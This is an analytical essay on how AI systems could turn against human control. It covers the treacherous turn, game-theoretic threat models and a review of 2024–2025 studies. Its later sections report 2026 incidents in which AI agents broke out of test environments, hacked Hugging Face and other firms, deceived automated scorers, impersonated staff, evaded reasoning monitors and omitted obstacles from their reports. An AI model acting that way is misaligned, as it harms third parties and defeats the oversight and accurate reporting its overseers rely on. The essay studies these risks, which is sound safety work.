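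But the argument from error correction doesn't show how strict control has to be. For a system that never resists, people need little more than a way to send updates and an off switch that works. They need much stricter control over a system that might resist and might be capable enough to succeed. Critics of the seven-step argument dispute whether such systems are likely. Error correction supports some form of human control almost regardless of who is right, but the case for very strict control depends on how likely such systems are.

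Developers have the same problem verifying corrigibility as they do verifying any other goal. A system that accepts small corrections today might not accept a large one later, so developers can't predict its future behaviour from its present cooperation. This is a reason to keep some containment as well as corrigibility.

The argument also assumes that people will use their power to make things better. They might instead make a good system worse, as a toddler would if she could stop a car in traffic, or use it to control other people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if several people had access to an aligned system capable of dominating humanity, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate the rest. A system that accepted every correction from whoever was in charge would make that easier. Proponents of strict control therefore have to say who should have the power to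 correct advanced AI, and who could stop those people from abusing it.

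## How a cooperative system could become a hostile one

A system that has behaved well for years might still start acting against people. Researchers have described several ways this could happen, and hardly any involve hatred.

The word "hostile" covers malice, a conflict of aims, and harm as a by-product. A man who poisons the dog next door because he hates its owner acts out of malice. If he poisons it because it keeps killing his hens, his aims conflict with the owner's. If he puts down slug pellets without thinking about the dog, and the dog eats them, its death is a by-product.

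In fiction, machines most often turn on people out of malice. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a military computer called AM kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Two other famous machines are less malicious than their reputation, and their stories are about conflicting aims. HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of a spaceship's crew after concluding that their willingness to shut it down endangers the mission. Colossus, a defence computer in a 1966 novel and a later film, takes over the world to prevent war, which is what its makers built it to do.

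According to the research literature, a capable AI system could be dangerous without malice if people were in the way of its goal. It could also harm people who weren't in its way, as a side effect of pursuing that goal. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose hill lies in a valley that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric project. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines a system that turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure to serve a goal people gave it, and destroys humanity incidentally. Such a system's aims would probably conflict with people's as soon as they tried to stop the construction.

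### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells a story about how careful people could be fooled. AI systems gradually take over driving trains, cars and military vehicles. Accidents happen, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic and a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer.

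A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world. The AI cooperates, and its behavior improves as the researchers make it more intelligent. By now an industry depends on the technology, and people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. The researchers let the system out, and disaster follows.

People learned from trucks and drones that smarter systems are safer, and this was true of those machines. But a weak system with a misaligned goal also behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, because it better understands that its operators will correct it or switch it off if it doesn't cooperate. Once it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters, it acts on the goal it had all along. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and argues that beyond this point greater intelligence makes a system more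 dangerous.

According to *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a weak agent cooperates because it has to trade with others for what it needs and avoid giving its operators a reason to shut it down or change its goals. Once it is strong enough, it may get more by taking what it needs, and it can resist its operators.

Bostrom warns that a system might not care about its own survival, for instance if it expected its programmers to replace it with a successor that had a similar goal. Such a system could accept shutdown willingly and still be dangerous, so testing whether it accepts shutdown would reveal little about its goals.

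The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that a treacherous turn is likely. He argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes very complicated. One reply, suggested by the Alignment Forum entry, is that many tasks reward the general skill that faking requires, but relatively few reward having exactly the goals that people have. It also seems that a system could get by with few lies if its work was useful and nobody asked about its long-term aims. Goertzel's argument is more convincing for systems barely capable of deception than for those very good at it.

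### Goals that fail in new conditions

A system can also turn harmful without planning to. Suppose engineers train one to run the gates of a reservoir and protect the villages downstream. In every year of the training data, keeping the water near a painted mark also kept the villages dry, so the system learns to keep the water at the mark rather than to protect the villages. One spring, there is so much snow in the mountains that the only safe course is to let most of the water out in advance. The system skilfully holds the level at the mark until the snow melts, and the villages flood.

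Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the agent that kept running to the coin's old position had the same fault. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein lists it among the technical barriers to alignment. A system with this fault keeps all its skill, which makes it more dangerous than one that breaks down.

The reservoir system isn't hiding its goal, so an engineer who simulated a snowy spring would see the problem at once. More varied tests therefore work well here, but they help much less against a system that behaves well because it expects to be tested. The reservoir system could come to behave that way too. If it understood that the engineers would correct its goal, and could plan around them, it would have a reason to hide the goal from them.

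The Alignment Forum entry describes a similar sequence. A system's abilities first carry over to many new fields while its earlier alignment doesn't, which some researchers call a "sharp left turn". The treacherous turn comes later, when the system is capable enough to take over.

### The same goal with more power

In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in ordinary ways, such as giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making money, and it gets better at these as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is intelligent enough to work out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would make him happier, and more reliably.

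The system's goal stays the same throughout, and during its cooperative years it has no secret plan. Its behavior changes because it can do something it couldn't do before. Bostrom counts this as a treacherous turn too, whether the system acts immediately or waits until the sponsor can't resist.

Giving an AI system new access can have the same effect as making it more intelligent. A program assigned to shorten a hospital's waiting list will find better ways to schedule operations if scheduling is all it can do. If the hospital also lets it edit patients' records, it can shorten the list by deleting names. This can happen without any retraining and after months of genuinely good results.

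Bengio compares AI systems to companies. Society wants companies to provide useful goods and services without doing harm, but gives them the simpler goal of making a profit within the law. This works fairly well for a small company, but a powerful one finds more loopholes and may lobby governments to change the law in its favour. He relates this to *wireheading*, a term from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to send a pleasurable current into its own brain until it starves. An AI system that found a way to supply its own reward might neglect everything else its designers wanted and do whatever kept the reward coming, which would make anyone able to cut off the reward a threat to it.

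### People who turn a system against others

Bengio thinks a dangerous AI system could most simply arise because somebody deliberately makes one. If the method became public and the hardware cheap, one person or a small group who wanted to kill a great many people could build it. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require enormous capital and expertise. He also argues that a developer's good intentions aren't enough, since users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. Making a chatbot insulting is a long way from making it lethal, but both depend on whether the developer's safeguards can withstand people who want to remove them.

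A thief who copied a well-behaved system could retrain it for another purpose, and an employee could release it out of conviction or for money. Containment that only restricts what the system does cannot stop people from stealing or releasing it.

People might also make a system dangerous without meaning any harm. Armies preparing for cyberwar and companies competing for customers may find that systems work better with more autonomy. Bengio compares this process to evolution, because thousands of engineers make small changes and the more powerful versions get copied. The result could be an uncontrollable system that nobody decided to build.

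Even an obedient system may be hostile to everyone except its owner. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if two groups of people in conflict each aligned an AI system with their own narrow interests, the systems would also be in conflict.

### Conflict over shutdown and ownership

Salib and Goldstein mainly worry that people might provoke a conflict by how they treat AI systems. Under present law, a system belongs to the company that made it, which may copy, change or delete it. Suppose the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent. The company would rather have a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so it has a strong incentive to shut the first system down, and that system has a strong incentive to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, and the system will then have a reason to act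 against all of them.

One model of the conflict is a game between people and AI systems strong enough to have some chance against humanity but weak enough to risk losing. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the systems down or retraining them, and an attack by AI systems is anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each side has reason to make the other's defeat permanent, because a beaten opponent might recover.

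If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. So both attack, and each gets a third of what it would have got if neither had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two parties each choose sensibly for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

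Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,000, perhaps because the fighting destroyed so much, neither side would gain by breaking the peace. The game would then be an *assurance game*, in which each side is content to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this alternative, but chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Their result is a warning about one plausible situation, and doesn't establish that people are in that situation.

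Cooperation can still fail in an assurance game if the two sides distrust each other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) names conditions for cooperation that current AI development fails to meet. Even developers can't see what their systems value, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with people who break an agreement.

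In his paper on war, Goldstein asks why the two sides wouldn't strike a deal. He uses a standard model in which two parties divide a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys part of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. If war would destroy a fifth and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. An equal split gives them 0.5 each, so both should prefer it.

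The deal fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division of the pot can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between people and AI systems. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, and there have been no earlier wars between them to learn from. Many people may also assume AI systems will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with them.

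A deal can also fail because neither side trusts the other to keep it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies an idea from the theory of conflict: a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the other party may prefer to act while it still can. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. He adds that an off switch is particularly hard to bargain over, because a system that agreed to have one would have less power to enforce the rest of the deal.

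People could try to lower the tension by promising not to shut AI systems down needlessly. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this would be enough by itself, because people couldn't make that promise credible as the systems grew more capable. They propose instead giving the systems rights to hold property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose the benefits of continuing trade if they became hostile.

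### When turning against people pays

A simple model connects the treacherous turn with the way people treat a system. Suppose a misaligned system can either keep cooperating or make one attempt to escape human control. Cooperating has a value of *c* to the system, a successful attempt has a value of 1, and a failed attempt has a value of 0. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected value of an attempt is also *p*, so attempting escape is the better option for the system when *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.3, for example, that happens when the chance of success is above 30 per cent.

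People can influence both numbers. Containment lowers the chance of success. Better treatment, meaning anything that gives a cooperating system more of what it seeks, raises *c*. A system that would get 0.6 if left running, but has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced first, has a *c* of 0.3. A guarantee against replacement, if the system believed it, would raise its threshold from 30 to 60 per cent.

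| Situation | Value of cooperating | Chance of success | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little containment, poor treatment | 0.3 | 50 per cent | Turning |
| Strong containment, poor treatment | 0.3 | 20 per cent | Cooperating |
| Little containment, better treatment | 0.6 | 50 per cent | Cooperating |
| Better treatment, but a more capable system | 0.6 | 80 per cent | Turning |
| The more capable system under stronger containment | 0.6 | 50 per cent | Cooperating |

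The model also shows how a gradual change in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. If *c* stays at 0.3 while the chance of success rises from 5 to 15 to 29 per cent, the system cooperates throughout. At 31 per cent, turning hostile serves its goal better, even though the goal has not changed and nobody has provoked the system.

The values of 0 and 1 only set the scale. If failure were worse for the system than 0, say −0.5, the threshold would rise from 30 to about 53 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening severe punishment adds little deterrence when the system already expects people to shut it down. In the model, a system that expects shutdown whatever it does has a *c* close to 0, so even a slim chance of success is worth taking.

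*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a related model, in which people may attempt a shutdown at any moment and the system can end that risk by confronting them, at a one-time loss to itself. It assumes that the confrontation always succeeds. This makes sense for a system that can reliably overpower people, but it means that containment can help only by increasing the system's loss from the confrontation.

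All of this applies only to a system that meets certain conditions, which Carlsmith lists in a later essay on when to worry about power-seeking. The system's behaviour must really come from planning, and it must carry out its plans without drifting to something else. It must understand its situation well enough to recognise a chance of gaining power, and it must consider such options when it searches for plans. It must also care about how its actions affect the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. For example, a system that has ten minutes to finish a piece of code has no time to benefit from stolen computers.

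Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions. He is less sure that turning hostile would be their best option overall. A system might have inhibitions like Thorstad's about robbing a bank, and these could outweigh a good chance of success. The reservoir system and the hospital program cause harm without weighing their options this way, so the model does not cover them.

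People disagree most about the size of *c*. One commenter on Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, puts the value of cooperating at close to zero for a misaligned system, because its values would hardly overlap with people's. Another thinks a system might do better by growing rich through trade and law than by seizing everything, even if seizing everything were easy. That would put *c* above 1 in the model, and the system would never turn hostile. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives one reason theft might not be worth much. People who expected to lose whatever they produced would produce only enough for themselves, and a very strong system would then gain more by ignoring them than by taking the little they had.

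Carlsmith concedes in the same discussion that there is no very clean argument for expecting systems to seek power when they couldn't take over easily. The argument is much simpler for a system that could. If it had a 95 per cent chance of success, cooperation would have to be worth at least 95 per cent as much to it as complete control. Good treatment is unlikely to make cooperation worth that much, so it becomes a weaker safeguard as systems become more capable. Carlsmith thinks that other AI systems, used as guards and competitors, might keep any single system's chance of success well below this level, but they might also join its attempt to take over.

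### What good behaviour can prove

Bostrom tells his story to answer people who say careful testing would show whether a system is safe. The philosopher John Danaher objects that this answer proves too much. If a dangerous system would behave perfectly until it was strong enough, no amount of good behaviour could show that a system was safe. By the same reasoning, a dangerous system might already exist and be waiting.

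Danaher compares belief in the treacherous turn to *sceptical theism*, a reply to the argument that a good God wouldn't allow so much suffering. Sceptical theists say God may have reasons people can't grasp, so apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God's goodness. Critics answer that people who accept this can't infer anything about God's intentions from what they see, including whether God is deceiving them. Someone who believes in the treacherous turn seems similarly unable to infer a machine's intentions from its good behaviour.

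The objection would be decisive only if dangerous systems never made mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is pretending to be safe, and that a pretender fails one test in 100 on average, while a safe system passes every test. After 100 passes, the chance that the system is a pretender has fallen to about 4 per cent. After 500, it is below one in 1,000. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of safety to the extent that a dangerous system would have behaved worse. This assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch a pretender. If all 500 tests share a weakness that the pretender can recognise, the later ones add almost nothing.

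The threshold model suggests that people learn very little when a system cooperates with only a 2 per cent chance of rebelling successfully, because a dangerous system would cooperate too. They would learn much more if it passed up a chance it believed was excellent. Containment should prevent a system from getting a real chance of that kind, so testers would have to rely on imitations that the system believed were real.

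Other evidence doesn't depend on the system's honesty. Engineers can check what it has access to and which tasks it can't do even when it has strong reasons to try. If it can't plan more than an hour ahead, it isn't waiting years for a chance to turn hostile. Researchers may also learn something from its internal workings, though they can't yet reliably read its goals from them.

Failed attempts would also be evidence, and there should be some if capabilities rise gradually. Goertzel's argument implies that a system trying to fake human values would slip up long before it became good at faking them, a possibility others have called the "sordid stumble". Systems may also misjudge their own strength. If *c* is 0.3, a system that puts its chance of success at 40 per cent when it is really 10 per cent will make the attempt, with a 90 per cent chance of failing.

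The prospect of replacement could also bring attempts forward. Suppose a system has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding now and would have a 70 per cent chance next year. It does better to wait only if its chance of being replaced before then is below 50 per cent. If developers replace their systems frequently, a dangerous one would have a reason to act early, when it would probably fail and people would find out. If many systems capable of trying went years without any such failure, that would be a reason to think the treacherous turn less likely.

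This depends on capabilities rising slowly enough. Goldstein cites research in which models suddenly became able to do tasks they had previously failed completely, and a system whose chance of success jumped from 5 to 80 per cent between versions might never make a failed attempt. People would also have to recognise what the failures meant. In Bostrom's story, people had plenty of accidents to learn from but took each one as a reason to build something smarter.

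## What tests and incidents have shown

If capable AI systems tended to turn against people, some should have tried too early and failed. Researchers can look for such failures in laboratory studies and real incidents. In the laboratory studies, mostly from 2024 and 2025, some models deceived their users, gamed their scores or resisted shutdown in staged situations. The 2026 incidents happened on real computers whose owners had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

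### How strong the laboratory evidence is

Uuk and colleagues collected 19 of these studies and assessed how much each one could prove. They first used the literature on how a power-seeking system might escape control to identify eight properties that would help it do so. Some studies bear on more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to judge.

Three raters independently scored each pair on three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of deception has low construct validity if a model could produce the same answers by repeating a story from its training data. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property, and *external validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The raters chose between "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided.

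A single "insufficient" score made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, two or three "reasonable" scores made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found against it. A majority of caution scores made it weakly plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies on each property. They called a property speculative if roughly as many studies found for it as against it.

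| Property | Studies | Verdict | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | The tasks were narrow, and many involved programming |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | One study found for it and one against |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been random or inconsistent |
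| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | The people taking part were cooperative and the conditions controlled |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a system) | 2 | Weakly plausible | The conditions were artificial, and the most worrying behaviour was rare |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | The scenarios were acute crises that steered models towards the behaviour |
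| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Self-knowledge is hard to tell apart from memorised text |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Most scenarios prompted or strongly guided the deception |

Uuk and colleagues rated no property as highly plausible, and summed up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, which could be quite high even if the evidence is weak. They declined to combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control as a whole, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties work together.

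The table also doesn't rank the dangers. Goal misgeneralisation gets a higher grade than autonomous replication, even though its grade rests on one study that may not have measured goal misgeneralisation at all. Both replication studies scored better on construct validity, but their results conflicted, which lowers the grade under the rules.

All three raters agreed on 60 per cent of their 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.24. This is partly because 79 per cent of all the ratings were "proceed with caution". Any two raters scoring at random in those proportions would agree nearly two times in three, and kappa measures only agreement beyond that level. A measure designed for such lopsided scores gave 0.67.

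Uuk and colleagues also calculated how the ratings would change if the raters had been stricter or more generous. Under strict scoring, six of the eight properties would be speculative, and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. Under generous scoring, agency and strategic deception would become highly plausible, and situational awareness would move from weakly implausible to weakly plausible. The evidence for deception is therefore the strongest, but it is open to dispute. Uuk and colleagues cite Summerfield and colleagues, who draw a comparison with the ape-language studies of the 1970s and warn that researchers may again be reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

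The review may overstate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results get more attention than null results, so the collection probably leans towards alarming findings. But a fully realistic test of whether a dangerous system could escape would risk an actual escape, so responsible researchers may never be able to produce strong evidence about the most dangerous properties, even if systems have them.

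The review's most important limit is that it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as already a generation behind. They call their result a baseline for monitoring and warn against treating it as an upper bound on the risk.

### Models that recognise tests

In the Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI systems as still unreliable on long tasks. Agents could dependably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but they struggled to recover from basic errors in longer ones. This suggests that the systems of that time would have struggled to escape human control for long, since a system operating on its own for months would make many errors and have to recover from them all.

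In the same report, Bengio and colleagues write that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Tests can also overstate danger because, they add, behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to ordinary use.

This finding fits poorly with the verdict of "weakly implausible" on situational awareness. The two differ partly because recognising a test is only one element of what Uuk and colleagues mean by the term. The age of the evidence also matters, because the strongest study against situational awareness found that models failed at tasks requiring it, and such failures are little evidence about later models.

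The trend had continued by late 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with two new models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. On most alignment tests the new models did about as well as the old one, though they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The blogger considers the similar scores bad news, arguing that evaluations become more misleading over time. A good score does seem to be weaker evidence of alignment when a model recognises more of the tests, but this doesn't show that the model is any less aligned.

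### The attack on Hugging Face

The laboratory studies lacked realism, but in July 2026 a real accident happened at OpenAI. The company was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from an internal research prototype, and that agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in some of it. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one and exposed a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face and went public two days later.

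METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* summarises press accounts of their findings. OpenAI had intended the 1,206 agents to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents pretended to run one command while running another.

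Explanations of the agents' motive largely agree. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, described the actions as unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Stuart Russell said in a speech reported in the same article that the agents went to steal information from another company because they had been told to do well in an exam. In both accounts, the agents harmed Hugging Face in pursuit of a good test result, without any hostility towards people.

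The agents' deception fits this picture, since the investigators found that it targeted an automated scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because people may rely on automated overseers, and a system that deceives an overseer also misleads the people who rely on it. Bengio and colleagues note in the *Singapore Consensus* that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations.

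In the attack, the agents acquired access that nobody had given them because it helped with their task, as Omohundro and Bostrom's theory of instrumental goals would have predicted. But they showed little sign of the drive to survive that the theory also predicts. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs deliberately so the group could gather information. Such an agent would pass a test of whether it accepts shutdown, but could still take part in a break-in.

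OpenAI clearly failed to keep its agents within a boundary, and for some days it didn't know what they were doing. It noticed nothing until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so it can't have stopped the attack. Russell adds that the agents came back and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Even so, the company regained control, and it investigated the incident and published an account within six weeks. The case could count as loss of control under the European Code of Practice, but it falls well short of the Safety Report's stricter definition. On Apollo's grid, it would lie much closer to deviation than to strict loss of control.

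### Boundaries that people left open

Between July and September, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. Hindustan Times reports that in each incident, someone had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

An early version of the model Opus 4.6 tried to abort, and when that failed, it got into an outside system and read someone's personal information. Opus 4.7 was targeting a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, where it copied user data and erased records. A research model that Anthropic used internally broke into accounts unrelated to its task, then withdrew. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and real systems installed it.

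Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that Anthropic's models reached three organisations between April and July because a third party had misconfigured an evaluation environment. It also describes a similar case in May, when one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three companies from a misconfigured test environment.

The main boundary was missing because of misconfiguration, so these models could reach real organisations without defeating it. Their task explains what they did next. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic or Google lost the ability to stop their models. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model tried to stop and couldn't, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory of power-seeking predicts. OpenAI seems to have found a related fault in its own tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account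 of the July events, gives difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the explanation.

The Opus 4.7 case also shows another way tests can go wrong. A model that has learned to attack invented companies may harm a real company by treating it as part of the exercise. Researchers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Attacking a real company by mistake would be a failure of judgement more than of loyalty, but the damage to the company, such as lost records, would be the same.

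In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported behaviour that is harder to blame on a badly configured network. Its researchers recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering (manipulating people) to get the results they were seeking. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In these cases, the models departed from the way they were supposed to carry out a task. The count shows that two companies' models can do this, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The gap between the models is weak evidence about which is safer unless both had the same opportunities.

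One earlier case looks more like the pursuit of resources in general. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission. It is unclear from the attempt what the money would have been for, or whether the system had any further plan.

### Cases from the autumn of 2026

OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September. The first batch, reported in Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, included a case of an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient". People choose how to describe such events, and although this phrase suggests rebellion, the agent could equally have removed the instruction to finish a task that it was blocking.

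In another loss of containment at OpenAI, a research model still in training got past its network isolation on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. The company regained control but stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says it can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

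In a case that began on 20 October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested how far agents would go with an impossible task. It told them to obtain the official answers to problems that didn't exist, supposedly from a mathematics test belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up. A Russian account, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, reports that about 40 agents probed Epoch's real website for confidential information and that agents posed as staff.

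Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its employees. Within three hours, Epoch recorded 487 messages, more than 36,000 requests to a decoy it had prepared, and over 200 attempts to reach its evaluation records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the switch and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

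The agents here followed their instructions, including the instruction to persist. Nobody had told them to break into a website or impersonate anyone, but a person ordered never to give up on an impossible job might do worse. It is more worrying that some of the agents could tell the copy from the original. Testers need imitations that a system mistakes for the real thing, and this case suggests that they will be hard to build.

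On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, this one outside cybersecurity testing. An agent whose working memory had been reset wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, no boundary or control was lost, and no harm resulted. OpenAI suspects, but says it is uncertain, that the behaviour came from training intended to make models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Of all these cases, this is the hardest to explain as the pursuit of a task, because copying somebody's email had no obvious connection with one.

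### Eighty losses of control

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the complaint alleges the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI gave that figure to Bonta's office, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that it counts cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint includes a June incident in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

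The number makes sense only if "loss of control" has a broad meaning. Under the Safety Report's definition, a company could not lose control 80 times. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose first report came out in September, uses a definition between these two, in which control is lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July attack arguably met that definition while it lasted, but an email script that never ran did not.

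Incident counts need the same care. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The previous peak, in March, was 10.5 a day. The centre tracks only reported incidents, and the Hugging Face attack had just made such reports newsworthy, so the 8 per cent rise could easily come from more reporting. The rate also does not measure severity.

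People can wrongly blame AI for technical failures. After a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the problems to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK. Stix and colleagues had warned about this danger of "crying wolf".

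### Early warning or ordinary security failure

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". But in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI" and blames a company culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

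Both sides have an interest in their version. An attorney general needs to show that the company was careless, and the company looks better if it was one of several facing a hard scientific problem than if it failed to watch its own network. But each version has independent support. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems' growing tendency to undermine control as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios. They also write that many recent incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

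Those two statements are compatible, because the attack required both OpenAI's weak isolation and the agents' tendency to cheat. Perfect isolation in July would have kept Hugging Face safe, but the agents would presumably still have tried to cheat and to hide it. Bonta's account concentrates on the isolation, which OpenAI's managers could have fixed with known methods. The warning-shot account concentrates on the tendency to cheat, which nobody yet knows how to remove.

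The two readings differ in their predictions about more capable systems. On the security reading, companies will close the gaps, as the operators of other dangerous technologies have learned to do. Anthropic's four incidents support this, since a properly disconnected computer would have prevented all of them. On the early-warning reading, a more capable system will find gaps faster than people can close them and do more with each one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a swarm like the one in July could soon do vastly more damage. The escape on 20 September is some evidence for the early-warning reading, because it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had every reason to be careful. But it is not strong evidence, because two months is a short time to rebuild a company's research systems.

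The incidents also do not settle whether a treacherous turn is likely. The July agents attacked while they were weak enough to be caught, left a large record of their messages, and were concerned with a test score. A system biding its time would do none of this. The failures so far have been clumsy and visible, as Goertzel's argument would lead one to expect. This will reassure some people, but the reassurance depends on failures remaining visible, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that monitoring is becoming harder.

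Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, treats detection as the central issue. She argues that developers locked down their systems quickly after the summer, but that their ability to notice a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. The July attack supports her view, because it was not discovered until six days after it ended. That delay would have mattered far more if the agents had been trying to stay hidden.

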